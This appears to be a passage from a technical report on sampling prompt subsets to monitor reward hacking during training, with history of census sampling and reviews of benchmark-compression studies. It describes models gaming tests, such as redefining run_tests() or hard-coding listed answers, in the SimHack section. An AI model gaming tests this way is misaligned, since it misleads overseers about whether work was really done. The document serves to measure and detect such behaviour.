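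The last safeguard is a second random subset, which gives an unbiased estimate however the developer chose the main panel. The sealed reserve that guards against panel wear can also serve as this subset. If someone picked the panel for the smallest rise among 20 seeds, the measured rise is about 5.4 points on the panel and about 10.3 on the second subset. But the second subset's standard error is 2.6 points, so the gap is a little under two standard errors. With 800 prompts in the second subset, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the gap would be hard to dismiss. Running 800 prompts at two checkpoints takes 1,600 rollouts, as many as running the 200-prompt panel at eight checkpoints.

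## Survey practice: the Italian census sample matched on seven averages

In November 1926, Italy's Central Institute of Statistics had to clear the rooms holding the household forms from the 1921 census. The custom had been to destroy such forms after publishing the results, but the institute's president decided to keep about 15% of them. Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani chose the sample by hand so that its averages would match the country's. Their 1929 paper, *Di una applicazione del metodo rappresentativo all'ultimo censimento italiano della popolazione*, gave an unusually thorough account of where the match failed. The sample became the standard example of the risks of hand matching, mainly because Neyman criticized it at length in 1934. Brewer, in *The Second Controversy*, describes that critique as particularly influential in the move toward random sampling.

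### How they chose 29 districts

The forms covered 8.3 million households in 8,354 communes, which belonged to 214 districts. The institute wanted a sample it could use to answer unforeseen questions about the whole country and to compare places. Gini and Galvani sampled whole districts rather than communes, because there were too many communes to choose among by judgment and their boundaries kept changing.

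They did consider drawing the districts at random. By their calculation, 29 random districts would come within 1.5% of the national average income only about 8% of the time, which implies a typical error of roughly 15%. They concluded that a deliberate choice would do better, and proceeded as follows:

1. They ranked the districts by birth rate, which they considered the most important variable, and took every tenth one.
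2. They added a few more so that the sample would cover all regions and include both large and medium-sized cities. The resulting 27 districts matched the national birth rate very well but did poorly on the other variables.
3. They added and swapped districts, checking the averages after each change, until all seven variables were acceptably close.

The final 29 districts had 5.7 million inhabitants, 15.4% of the population.

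| Average | Country | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Births per 1,000 people | 30.23 | 30.54 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 17.54 | 17.59 |
| Marriages per 1,000 people | 10.45 | 10.34 |
| Males over 10 who work in farming | 47.36% | 45.37% |
| People living in built-up places | 73.25% | 74.69% |
| Income per taxpayer (lire) | 4,153 | 4,269 |
| Altitude (meters) | 171.35 | 170.49 |
| Natural increase per 1,000 people (not matched) | 12.70 | 12.95 |
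| People per square kilometer (not matched) | 129.6 | 114.7 |

The match was good but not exact. Gini and Galvani called a difference of up to 1.5% excellent, and four of the seven variables met that standard. Income was off by 2.8%. The farming and built-up shares were off by 7% to 8% on Gini and Galvani's scale for percentages, which is stricter than an ordinary relative error.

### Where the sample failed

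Gini and Galvani checked only two averages that they had not matched. The first was natural increase, which is births minus deaths. They had already matched the sample on birth and death rates, so a close result was nearly guaranteed, and the error was 2%. The second was population density, which was 11.5% too low in the sample. The sample contained none of the most crowded districts, such as Naples, Milan and Livorno. Removing those three from the national figures lowers the density from 129.6 to 122.8, which accounts for almost half the gap.

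The sample reproduced the differences between districts less well. Gini and Galvani measured these differences with the concentration ratio now known as the Gini index, which is zero when all values are equal. The sample's index was within 10% of the country's for births and deaths, but further off for the other seven variables, by as much as 30% for the farming share.

The sample reproduced the relationships between variables worst of all. Of the 36 correlations among the nine variables, 32 were off by more than 10% and 16 by more than 100%. Marriage rates had practically no correlation with income across the country (−0.01) but a clear negative one in the sample (−0.40). The correlation between income and density was 0.33 in the country and 0.83 in the sample.

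Some of these errors come from having only 29 districts. In a random sample of that size, a correlation near zero has a standard error of almost 0.2, so many correlations would have been badly off anyway. A random draw would also have included Naples only 14% of the time. Hand matching may therefore have been no worse than a random draw of 29 districts, and for average income it was probably much better. But the results do show that close agreement on seven averages is poor evidence of agreement on anything else. Gini and Galvani similarly concluded that a sample can be representative only of particular aspects of particular variables.

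### Neyman's critique

The 1929 study already included the condition for matching to work, which is that an unmatched variable must be either a linear function of the matched ones or unrelated to them. Its average will then also be about right if the sample is large enough. In a linear relationship, one more birth per 1,000 people, for example, goes with the same change in income whether the birth rate is low or high, so districts above and below the average offset each other. If the relationship is curved, two samples with the same average birth rate can have quite different average incomes.

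Neyman objected that statisticians usually can't know whether the condition holds. He plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts and found a line that was far from straight. He could do this only because the figures for the whole country existed. With only the sample, he argued, testing the assumption would take an extensive new inquiry, and without it nobody could say how accurate the estimates were. (The district figures are still public, in SDAResources' *gini data*, a data set for the programming language R.)

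He also constructed an example with nine imaginary districts. As he made the relationship more curved, the error of Gini and Galvani's estimate from one matched sample of four districts grew from 0 to 0.71, 1.43 and 2.14. A stratified estimate from the same four districts was off by 0.08 every time, because it makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship.

His other objection was that the sample consisted of a few very large units. He compared this to betting £100 at once on an even chance, whereas someone who makes a hundred £1 bets can be fairly sure of winning or losing no more than £15 or £20. The Italian sample had 29 districts, but Rome, Genoa and Padua contained 38.5% of its inhabitants. By a standard formula (the square of the sample's total population divided by the sum of the squared district populations), it averaged out differences only about as well as 14 districts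 of equal size.

The organizers of the survey of Polish workers, on which Neyman had advised, instead divided the country into 113 strata and drew at random 1,621 of 123,383 small areas of about 250 people each. This was only 1.3% of the areas but 56 times as many units as in the Italian sample, and the random draw let Neyman calculate the likely size of the error. For Italy, he suggested using the 214 districts as strata and drawing communes from each. Gini and Galvani had conceded in a footnote that a random sample of communes would have been better than one of districts, and a stratified sample of communes probably better still, but they thought it too difficult to stratify on several variables at once.

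### Replies in 1934

Arthur Bowley, who had worked out a theory of hand-matched samples in the 1920s, opened the discussion of Neyman's paper. He did not defend the method, and said he had already "damned it with very faint praise" in his own report. He objected to Neyman's confidence intervals, which he suspected were a "confidence trick". Bowley wanted the probability that the true value lies within a particular interval. Neyman replied that a 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure, used repeatedly, gives an interval that contains the true value. Error bars on a prompt subset have the same meaning, so they require a random selection rule.

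Oskar Anderson, who had directed a farm survey in Bulgaria, gave the main defense of matching. His team sorted about 5,000 villages into 28 groups and chose 100 villages whose farm sizes matched those of their groups. They had a small staff and one month in early spring, when snow and water made travel difficult. Anderson estimated that a random sample would have needed about 1,000 villages. He argued that matching works well if the matched variable is closely related to the one being estimated. For example, one could estimate people's average right-arm length by measuring ten people whose left arms are of average length. Matching on the color of their ties would be much less useful.

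Neyman agreed that the method can succeed in such cases, but pointed out that choosing people near the average is not the best use of the information. If the sample includes both very short and very long left arms, a regression estimates the relationship more precisely. A wide range also shows whether the relationship is linear. In Polish data, farm income often had no linear relationship with farm size and spending, and Neyman expected Anderson's method to give biased estimates there.

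### Keeping the match and restoring the randomness

In assessing the Italian sample, later statisticians distinguished balance from randomness. A sample is *balanced* if its estimates for some known variables equal the true values, and *random* if its units are drawn by chance with known probabilities. Langel and Tillé (2011), in *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory*, treat the 1929 sample as an early attempt at balance that lacked randomness. They judge its results somewhat too harshly. They report a very poor match for most other variables, but the original tables compare only two unmatched averages, and one of those was close. Their main point, that a sample can be both balanced and random, is sound.

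Frank Yates is credited with an early way to balance a random sample. He started with a random sample, drew another unit at random, and swapped it in if it improved the balance, repeating this until the balance was good enough. His method resembles the swapping by Gini and Galvani, except that the candidates are drawn at random. Like redrawing under a fixed rule, it can change the inclusion probabilities in ways that are hard to calculate.

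Jean-Claude Deville and Yves Tillé solved this problem in 2004 with the *cube method*. For prompts, it works as follows:

1. Give every prompt a value equal to its intended inclusion probability, such as 0.1 for 200 prompts out of 2,000.
2. Find a set of small increases and decreases in these values that leaves the expected subset size and all the matched averages unchanged.
3. Apply these changes, or their exact opposites, until some prompt's value reaches 0 or 1. Choose between the two directions at random, with odds that keep every prompt's value the same on average.
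4. A prompt at 1 is in the subset and a prompt at 0 is out. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the other prompts until no suitable changes remain.
5. Decide the last few prompts at random by relaxing the matching conditions, again with odds that preserve their values on average.

The name refers to a cube with one dimension per prompt. Each corner is a possible subset, and the values are the coordinates of a point inside the cube.

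In the earlier pool of three prompts, with base hack rates of 0%, 50% and 100%, the developer wants to choose one. Redrawing until the average matches always selects the middle prompt. The cube method starts each prompt with a selection probability of 1/3. It can preserve the subset size and the average only by raising the two outer probabilities equally and lowering the middle one by twice as much, or the reverse. With probability 1/3, it selects the middle prompt. Otherwise, it excludes the middle prompt and leaves the outer two at 1/2 each, and a coin flip decides between them. Each prompt has exactly a 1/3 chance of selection, but two times out of three the subset doesn't match the average.

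The mismatch is much smaller in a realistic subset, because the number of prompts left for step 5 is at most the number of matching conditions. Matching seven averages and the subset size makes eight conditions, so at most eight prompts are left undecided, which matters little in a subset of 200. The Italian sample had only 29 districts, so up to eight undecided districts would have been a serious problem.

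Langel and Tillé note that balancing reduces the variance to that of the residuals from a regression on the matched variables. The cube method therefore gains about as much precision as rule-based redrawing. If the only conditions are a fixed whole number of prompts from each stratum, the cube method is the same as stratified sampling. It becomes useful when a developer wants to match several continuous variables, such as prompt length and number of tool calls, without the bias that redrawing can cause.

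### What applies to prompts

The problem with curved relationships applies fully to prompts. Suppose training teaches the model a hack that works only on the sometimes-hacked prompts, raising their hack rate from 25% to 90% while the rates on other prompts stay the same.

| Subset | Never / sometimes / often hacked | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,700 / 240 / 60 | 5.4% | 13.2% (+7.8) |
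| Hand-matched, no often-hacked prompts | 157 / 43 / 0 | 5.4% | 19.4% (+14.0) |
| Hand-matched, no sometimes-hacked prompts | 187 / 0 / 13 | 5.2% | 5.2% (0) |
| Proportional allocation | 170 / 24 / 6 | 5.4% | 13.2% on average (+7.8) |

Both hand-matched subsets start within 0.2 points of the pool. One then shows almost twice the true rise and the other shows none, and neither contains the prompts that would reveal the error. Matching the pool's share of prompts in each stratum, rather than only its overall average, prevents this error.

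A prompt panel can also misrepresent relationships, as the Italian sample did. A panel that matches the pool's average hack rate and average prompt length can still mislead a developer about whether the model hacks more on long prompts. To measure that relationship, the developer should stratify on prompt length and hack rate together.

Neyman's objection to sampling a few large units mostly does not apply to a panel of 200 prompts, because each prompt has only 0.5% of the weight, whereas Rome alone had 17% in the Italian sample. A prompt's outcome also lies between 0 and 1, so no single prompt can distort an average the way Naples distorts density. This advantage disappears if the 200 prompts come from only ten task families, which would be fewer units than the 29 Italian districts.

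Gini and Galvani's reason for abandoning random sampling is also weaker for prompts. The same calculation gives a similar answer, since a simple random subset of 200 has an average base hack rate within 1.5% (0.08 percentage points) of the pool's only about 6% of the time. But a pool of 2,000 has enough prompts in each stratum for a stratified random draw, which removes most of that mismatch without hand-picking.

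A developer can also repeat Neyman's check of the straight-line assumption by running the whole pool once at a late checkpoint and plotting the new hack rates against the base rates. The result applies only to that checkpoint, so a developer whose subset depends on the assumption would need to repeat the check after further training.

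## Resampling experiments: how well small benchmark subsets stand in for the whole

Researchers can test rules for choosing subsets using public leaderboard data, which records how hundreds of models answered every question in a benchmark. They choose a subset by some rule, estimate a model's full score from its stored answers to those questions, and compare the estimate with the actual score. They can repeat this thousands of times because no model has to be run again.

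Most of these experiments divide the models into *source models* and *target models*. The researcher uses the source models' results on every question to choose the subset and often to fit a formula that converts subset results into a full score. The target models answer only the subset. In monitoring, the source models are the base model and any checkpoints from earlier runs that answered every prompt in the pool, and the target models are the checkpoints of the current run.

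### Choosing representative questions

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, describe two well-known methods from 2024. One of them, *Anchor Points*, by Vivek and colleagues, groups questions on which the source models' confidence rises and falls together, then takes the most central question from each group. A weighted version counts each chosen question in proportion to the size of its group.

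*tinyBenchmarks*, by Polo and colleagues, uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The theory assigns each model an ability score and each question a few parameters that relate ability to the chance of a correct answer. The method groups questions with similar parameters and selects the one nearest the center of each group. Its best-known subset is a 100-question version of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

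Both methods resemble stratified sampling with one question per stratum, except that the researcher takes the central question instead of drawing one at random. The other questions have no chance of being chosen, so the estimate for a new model may be biased. The methods work only if questions that got similar results from the source models also get similar results from new models.

### A random sample plus a regression

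*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 benchmark prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark and 50 questions per target model. In one experiment, a random quarter of the models were targets and the rest were sources. In the other, the lowest-scoring half were sources and the top 30% were targets. The table gives the average absolute error for some of the methods, in percentage points.

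| Method | Targets similar to sources | Targets better than sources |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor Points with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the targets resembled the sources, a random sample was hard to beat if a regression, rather than a simple average, converted its results into a score. The regression was fitted on the source models to predict the full score from the outcomes on the 50 questions, and it cut the error by 37% on average. Searching 10,000 random samples for the one that predicted best lowered the error only from 2.9 points to 2.7, so the choice of questions mattered much less than the method of converting answers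 into a score.

The paper also states that a plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions. The mean errors it reports contradict this, since the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 random questions and the regression had an error of 2.9 with 50.

When the targets were better than the sources, the regression's error was about three times that of the plain average. Extra questions hardly helped, which is a sign of bias rather than random error. With 200 questions, the regression was still off by 11.1 points and the plain average by only 2.0. The method was ridge regression, which pulls its predictions toward the average of the models it was fitted to. Those were all weak models, so it probably underestimated the stronger ones.

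Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that still beat the plain average overall. It uses a regression, fitted on the subset, to predict the target's outcome on each question from the source models' outcomes. Because AIPW is the difference estimator that Fogliato and colleagues describe, poor predictions reduce its precision but cause no lasting bias. For the better targets, it beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks, but the average gain was only 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200.

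### Why training resembles the failing case

A developer monitors a run to catch the model doing something the base model rarely did. Suppose the source data come from earlier runs in which the hack rate always stayed below 6%. A regression fitted to those data has no examples of a checkpoint at 30%, so it would probably underestimate that checkpoint's hack rate. Early in the new run, when checkpoints still resemble the base model, the regression would look very accurate, and a developer who validated it then would trust it later.

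Zhang and colleagues checked whether estimation error depends on how similar the target model is to the source models. They measured similarity by how often the target and source models were right or wrong on the same questions, beyond chance. Error tended to be larger for less similar targets with nearly every method except the plain average. AIPW also showed this tendency, because its predictions become less useful for unfamiliar models.

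The comparison with training isn't exact. A checkpoint shares its architecture and most of its behavior with the base model, so on most prompts it may be easier to predict than an unrelated model from a leaderboard. But a developer needs the estimate to be accurate on the prompts where behavior has changed, and the base model's results are of little help in predicting those.

### Questions on which models disagree

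In *DISCO*, Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) object that splitting models by performance is an artificial stress test, so they split by date, using models published before January 13, 2024 as sources and later ones as targets. Their method ranked the later models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.987, compared with 0.986 for a random split. A split by date is a realistic test for a leaderboard, where many new models are variants of old ones. It is less reassuring for a monitor, because the newer models may not behave in any way that the source models didn't.

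DISCO selects the questions on which the source models disagree most. To score a question, it takes the highest probability any source model assigns to each answer option and adds these up. The sum is 1 if all models give the same probabilities, and larger if different models favor different options. A random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) then estimates the target model's score on the full benchmark from its answer probabilities on the 100 questions with the highest sums.

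On MMLU, the average error was 1.07 points, compared with 3.45 for the plain average of 100 random questions. Most of the improvement came from the random forest, which reduced the error to 1.81 points with randomly chosen questions. Choosing questions by disagreement reduced it by another 0.74 points.

Rubinstein and colleagues suggest using DISCO for frequent tracking during training, but they tested it on 424 leaderboard models, not on checkpoints. It also requires full-pool results from many source models, and few developers have these for even a hundred related models. With 382 source models the rank correlation was 0.987, but with 30 it was 0.844, worse than the 0.916 from a random sample. The method also requires a fixed set of answer options with a probability for each, so Rubinstein and colleagues consider it unsuitable for open-ended tasks, where reward hacking usually occurs.

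The selection rule is also a problem for monitoring. It favors prompts on which the source models disagree, so prompts on which none of them hacked score low and are left out of the subset. The omitted prompts would largely come from the never-hacked stratum, where new misbehavior may first appear.

### How many questions, and does the choice matter?

Yauney and colleagues asked how far apart two models' scores must be for a subset to rank the models correctly at least 80% of the time. They used stored results for up to 470 models and compared four selection methods with two kinds of random sampling. With only 10 questions, Anchor Points did best. But no method could reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or less than 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

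With about 250 questions, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and all of them could reliably rank models 2 points apart. With 1,000 questions, Anchor Points performed worst. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of its groups then contained a single question, while the largest 10% held half the benchmark, with only one question representing each group.

Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time requires a true difference of only about 0.84 standard errors, compared with 2.8 under the standard Miller uses for planning. A subset that reliably ranks models 2 points apart can therefore detect a rise by Miller's standard only if it is at least about 6 or 7 points. Yauney and colleagues advise larger test sets for tracking fine differences during training. Among 32 similar models with 8 billion parameters, about half of all pairs were too close for a 25-question subset to rank reliably, and a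 fifth were still too close with 1,000 questions.

Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *MINCE*, start from the number of questions and leave the choice to chance. Their procedure needs full results from only 7 models:

1. Draw 10,000 random subsets at each of several sizes.
2. For each subset, find the largest error among the 7 models.
3. At each size, take the 95th percentile of these worst errors.
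4. Choose the first size at which the last step up lowered that figure by less than 1 point.
5. Draw one random subset of that size and keep it for all future tests.

This gave 1,500 questions for MMLU, 400 of the 1,319 in the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and 250 of the 541 in IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. But the stopping point depends heavily on the step size. The researchers increased the MMLU subset in steps of 500. Since the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the subset size, steps of 100 would have ended the search at about 400 questions. It is better to decide what error is acceptable and choose the subset size that achieves it.

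At the chosen sizes, Das and colleagues also tried stratifying by subject or instruction type and clustering questions by meaning. Over 100 seeds, neither was clearly better than simple random sampling. On MMLU, for example, all three methods had an average error of 0.85 points.

They also compared their subsets with tinyBenchmarks. On MMLU, the average error for the 7 models was 0.44 points with their own subset and 5.26 points with tinyBenchmarks, but their subset had 15 times as many questions. It is fairer to compare tinyBenchmarks with a random sample of the same size, 100 questions. Rubinstein and colleagues found an average error of 3.45 points with such samples, though on a different set of models. TinyBenchmarks, which was fitted to about 300 earlier models, may therefore have done worse on these 7 than a random sample would have.

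A compressed version of Phi-4-mini scored 62.4% on all of IFEval but 54.2% on the subset, which looks worrying for anyone who monitors a changing model. The gap was 8.2 points, compared with 1.8 for the uncompressed model. Das and colleagues attribute it to the combination of compression and this benchmark. But a random draw is as reliable for a compressed model as for an uncompressed one, and the gap is more than three standard errors, so either the draw was extremely unlucky for this model or something else differed between the full run and the subset run. A developer who finds such a gap should first rerun the same prompts under both setups.

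Choosing prompts for their variety did not help either. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, removed prompts with similar text until no two remaining ones were close together. They tested 2,558 configurations with 66 models on four benchmarks. Different seeds produced nearly the same model rankings, but random subsets of the same size were slightly closer to the full benchmark's ranking on average, so consistent results across seeds do not show that a selection method is more accurate than chance. The paper's control tests suggest that this is because prompts with similar text are not interchangeable, even though they tend to share a category and a difficulty level.

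### Grouping by past outcomes

Subject and wording are weak guides to how a model will do on a question, and past results can be much better. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues found this with coding agents in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026), using 31,779 stored attempts from 58 benchmark runs. They used only earlier runs to choose each subset, as a developer would have to. They grouped tasks by whether the agent had passed, failed or given mixed results, and sampled each group in proportion to its size. This cut the median error by 31% to 51% compared with simple random sampling.

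These gains agree with the theorem by Fogliato and colleagues that the best strata group items with similar expected outcomes. A developer monitoring training should expect smaller gains, because 45 of the 58 runs were reruns of the same agent in the same configuration, which made past outcomes an unusually good guide to future ones.

Ayyad and colleagues then replaced the random draw within each group with a selection based on the records of the attempts. They removed phrases such as "tests passed" that reveal the outcome, converted each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and took the tasks closest to the average from each group. With subsets of 5% and 10% of the tasks, this lowered the average error by a further 3% to 11%. It lowered the worst error by 4% to 11% compared with a typical random draw from the groups, and by 38% to 46% compared with an unlucky one (the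 95th percentile).

The large gain over unlucky draws offers limited reassurance to a developer who will use one panel for a whole run. A fixed panel has only one draw, so it can't have an unlucky one in such a test, but it can still be a poor choice for a future agent. The researchers can't calculate how likely that is from the selection rule. The further 3% to 11% is also small, and some of it may come from picking the best of 76 configurations after seeing the results. Grouping by outcome contributed much more. Without it, the average error rose by 30% to 37%.

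### Dividing the budget among strata

Once the questions are divided into strata, the evaluator must decide how many to take from each. Liu and colleagues tested several allocations on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 3,000 MMLU questions. They used a model with 2 billion parameters to form the strata and one with 9 billion as the target. The table shows each allocation's squared error relative to that of a simple random sample, averaged over subsets of 50 to 800 questions.

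| Allocation | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each stratum | 90.9% |
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Neyman allocation with the small model's variances and an offset | 83.7% |
| Neyman allocation with the target's true variances | 82.8% |

The small model's variances captured nearly all of the possible gain, but that gain was modest. Knowing the target's variances perfectly would help the developer only as much as adding about 21% more questions to a simple random sample. Differences of a few points in these results are uncertain. With 100 questions, for example, the small model's variances appeared to beat the true ones, 80.7% to 85.7%, which can only be simulation noise.

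Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer target labels than simple random sampling for the same precision. That range doesn't include the compute needed to run the small model on every question, and in monitoring, the base model's rollouts take considerable compute.

They also tested an older approach that sets each question's chance of selection by the small model's uncertainty, then gives more weight to the questions that were less likely to be picked. It did no better than simple random sampling. Sometimes the small model was confident about a question and the larger one was not. Such a question was unlikely to be picked but had a huge weight if it was, so a few of them could dominate the estimate. A prompt that had never been hacked but starts to produce hacks would have the same effect.

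The experiments by Morikawa and colleagues show most clearly the danger of relying on estimated variances. Their simulated pool had five strata with error rates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%, and the 2% stratum made up half of the pool. If the pilot takes two items from each stratum, the fewest their method allows, the two outcomes in the 2% stratum are identical 96% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, and a rule that uses this estimate without adjustment (a *plug-in rule*) never samples the stratum again.

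If neither pilot item was an error, the estimate counts half the pool as error-free, however large the total budget becomes. The 5% stratum is also counted as error-free about 90% of the time. By a rough calculation, such a rule would give an average estimate below 2% for this pool, although the true error rate is 5.15%. The rule therefore mostly underestimates failures.

This also explains why the plug-in rules looked worse with larger budgets. As the budget grew from 100 items to 2,000, the best allocation became more precise, but the plug-in rules could not correct their estimates for strata they had stopped sampling. A rule that set the whole allocation after the pilot went from 3.8 to 38 times the squared error of the best allocation. A rule that updated its variance estimates after every item went from 4.7 to 79 times. Morikawa and colleagues found the same pattern with a real classifier's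 mistakes on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, where the two rules reached 16 and 34 times the best allocation's squared error.

A pilot of five items per stratum almost eliminated the problem for outcomes on a continuous scale, but it would not do so for rare yes-or-no outcomes. With an error rate of 2%, five pilot outcomes are all the same about 90% of the time, and it takes 149 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

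The researchers' own method, *TS-Neyman*, draws a plausible variance at random for each stratum before every step, so a stratum with no errors so far still gets some items. Its squared error stayed within about 15% of the best on the simulated pool. The researchers did not test proportional allocation, but by the variance formula its squared error would be 1.14 times the best for this pool. That is about as good as TS-Neyman at its worst, and proportional allocation needs no pilot.

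### Accuracy and rare misbehavior

Nearly all of these experiments measure accuracy and none measures reward hacking, which limits how far the reported gains apply to monitoring. An average error of 1 percentage point is small when accuracy is 70%, but it is as large as the hack rate itself when that rate is 1%. Most of the experiments also use one stored answer per question and a reliable answer key, so they don't include the noise of fresh rollouts or a grader's mistakes.

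Rare outcomes also give the prediction methods little to learn from. With a hack rate of 1%, a random subset of 50 prompts contains no hacks 61% of the time. AIPW would then fit its predictions to 50 zeros, predict zero everywhere and return an estimate of zero, the same as the plain average.

Accuracy may also be easier to predict from other models' results, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Item response theory depends on such regularities. Hacking could be different because it depends on whether a task has an exploitable flaw and whether the model has learned to use it. If a model learns a new exploit during training, the affected prompts may have nothing in common in the source models' results. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

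The guarantee for random sampling doesn't depend on any such pattern, so it applies to hack rates as well as accuracy. A developer who wants the extra precision of a prediction method should first test it on full-pool results from a past run in which hacking increased. If no such run exists, the plain weighted estimate is safer.

### Filtering against one model

Developers sometimes use a model's results to clean up a test set, for example by removing questions it can answer for the wrong reasons. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tried this with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, only the answer options, in eight random orders. It chose the right option 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, apparently because the wrong options often read less like real law.

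Ovcharov removed every question that the model got right at least five times out of eight, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20% on these without the question, so the set appeared clean, but GPT-5.6, a stronger model not used in the filtering, still scored 52%. After correcting for models' tendency to favor certain answer positions, Ovcharov found that four of 18 other models had a sizable advantage over guessing and the rest had little or none. Most of the other models also did well on the questions the filter removed, so it did identify a real weakness, but it could not detect clues that only a stronger model can use.

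A developer could make the same mistake by repairing or removing every test prompt that the base model exploits. The base model's hack rate would then be near zero, but a later checkpoint might find flaws that the base model missed. Such repairs can be worthwhile, but a low starting rate after them is not evidence that the prompts are hard to exploit.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows how filtering questions distorts the scores of the models used to filter them. Some benchmarks keep a question only if few models on a panel solve it. When the number of other models that solve a question is already at the maximum allowed, the question stays if the remaining model fails and is removed if it succeeds. Counting a model's own answers in the filtering can therefore only lower its score on the final benchmark or leave it unchanged.

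The effect also appeared in answers that were not used for the filtering. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, Li found a penalty when the same models answered in a different prompt format. When one family of models filled half of the panel, other members of that family also did slightly worse. Li also cites an earlier study by Phang and colleagues, in which a model fell in the ranking after the researchers filtered the questions against its pretrained base. Every checkpoint in a training run is also trained from the base model, so filtering prompts by the base model's behavior is likely to affect the checkpoints' results too.

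Li gives an identity that shows how much the missing questions can matter. If a filter removes a share W of the questions, the difference between two models on the full set is

(1 − W) × difference on the kept questions + W × difference on the removed questions

The same holds for two checkpoints. In the 2,000-prompt example, dropping the never-hacked prompts removes 85% of the pool. If the hack rate falls by 8 points on the remaining prompts, a 1.4-point rise on the removed ones is enough to cancel the fall.

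## Records of training runs: what small prompt sets showed and missed

Leaderboard data cover hundreds of models but no training runs, so they can't show how hacking takes over during training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) recorded this step by step in 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems from LeetCode. They trained two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, under 33 recipes. A recipe consists of the starting model, the training prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt.

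### 325 runs with known loopholes

The models earned full reward either for solving a problem or for passing a weaker check. In the *overwrite* environment, which accounts for 305 of the runs, the model can pass by defining the test function run_tests() itself, as in the date-sorting example. In the *lazy* environment, the prompt asks for the simplest code that passes a few listed examples, so the model can hard-code their answers.

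A program labeled each rollout as correct, a hack or "other" by running the code on hidden tests. This avoids using a judge model, whose error rates could drift, but the rules are strict. In the lazy environment, a rollout counts as a hack only if it passes every listed example and fails every hidden test. A hard-coded answer that happens to pass one hidden test is labeled "other".

Deng and colleagues define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. By default, a step has 256 rollouts, but they cover only 16 of the overwrite pool's 992 prompts, with 16 rollouts on each. Suppose the model always hacks on 40% of the pool's prompts and never on the rest. Each step then has about a 28% chance of including at least 8 prompts that the model hacks, which is enough to meet the onset threshold. The run would probably meet the threshold within a few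 steps, even though the hack rate across the pool is still only 40%.

Some recipes also sort the prompts. One orders them from lowest to highest base-model hack rate, so the hack rate in training rises partly because the prompts change. A fixed panel avoids this problem.

### Starting rates, recipes and luck

A higher hack rate before training did not reliably lead to an earlier onset of hacking. Deng and colleagues show that a model with a higher starting rate took much longer to reach a 50% hack rate. They also note that a model that rarely hacks at first can find the exploit and quickly start using it more often.

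The training recipe also affected when hacking began. From the same starting model, using more rollouts per prompt could make it start earlier. A hack that appears once in 1,000 rollouts turns up in about 23% of steps with 256 rollouts but in 64% of steps with 1,024, so training has more chances to reinforce it. Hacking also started earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in the run, when few correct rollouts compete with the hacks.

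Runs of the same recipe also differed a lot. Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times with each of eight recipes, then repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average. For one recipe, with a low learning rate, the difference was zero, probably because none of its runs reached half and all of them were assigned the final step as their onset. Without that recipe, the average is 27%. If the variation is roughly normal, a single run's onset typically differs from its recipe's median by about a third.

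So even a perfect measurement of H(t) describes only one run. A developer who saw hacking take over at step 150 in one run shouldn't wait until step 140 of the next to look closely. To find out which of two recipes is safer, a developer may learn more from running each a second time than from using a larger subset.

Deng and colleagues then tried to predict the onset without running the recipe. Their simulator stores, for each training prompt, the probabilities of a correct rollout, a hack and anything else, and works as follows:

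1. Start from the rates measured on the starting model.
2. Draw random outcomes for the prompts that the recipe schedules at this step.
3. Compare each outcome's reward with the other rewards on the same prompt, as the real training algorithm does.
4. Update the probabilities of all prompts, including those that were not in this step.

Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

Δ(t+1) = (1 + η × A) × Δ(t) + η × b

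Here Δ is the change in a prompt's log-odds since the start and η is the learning rate. A measures how strongly the step's outcomes amplify a change already under way, and b is a push that doesn't depend on earlier changes. The researchers fitted both to ten runs of the smaller model. The simulator's median onset for the larger model was off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the eight recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one, compared with 0.67 for a ranking from five real runs of each recipe.

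This is impressive, but it takes more compute than it may seem. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. The researchers also measured the base rates in the overwrite environment with 1,024 rollouts on each of the 992 prompts, or about a million rollouts in total. Generating that many would take 20 average runs of the larger model at the default settings. The simulator is also limited to the training prompts and the loophole it was fitted to.

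### What this means for strata

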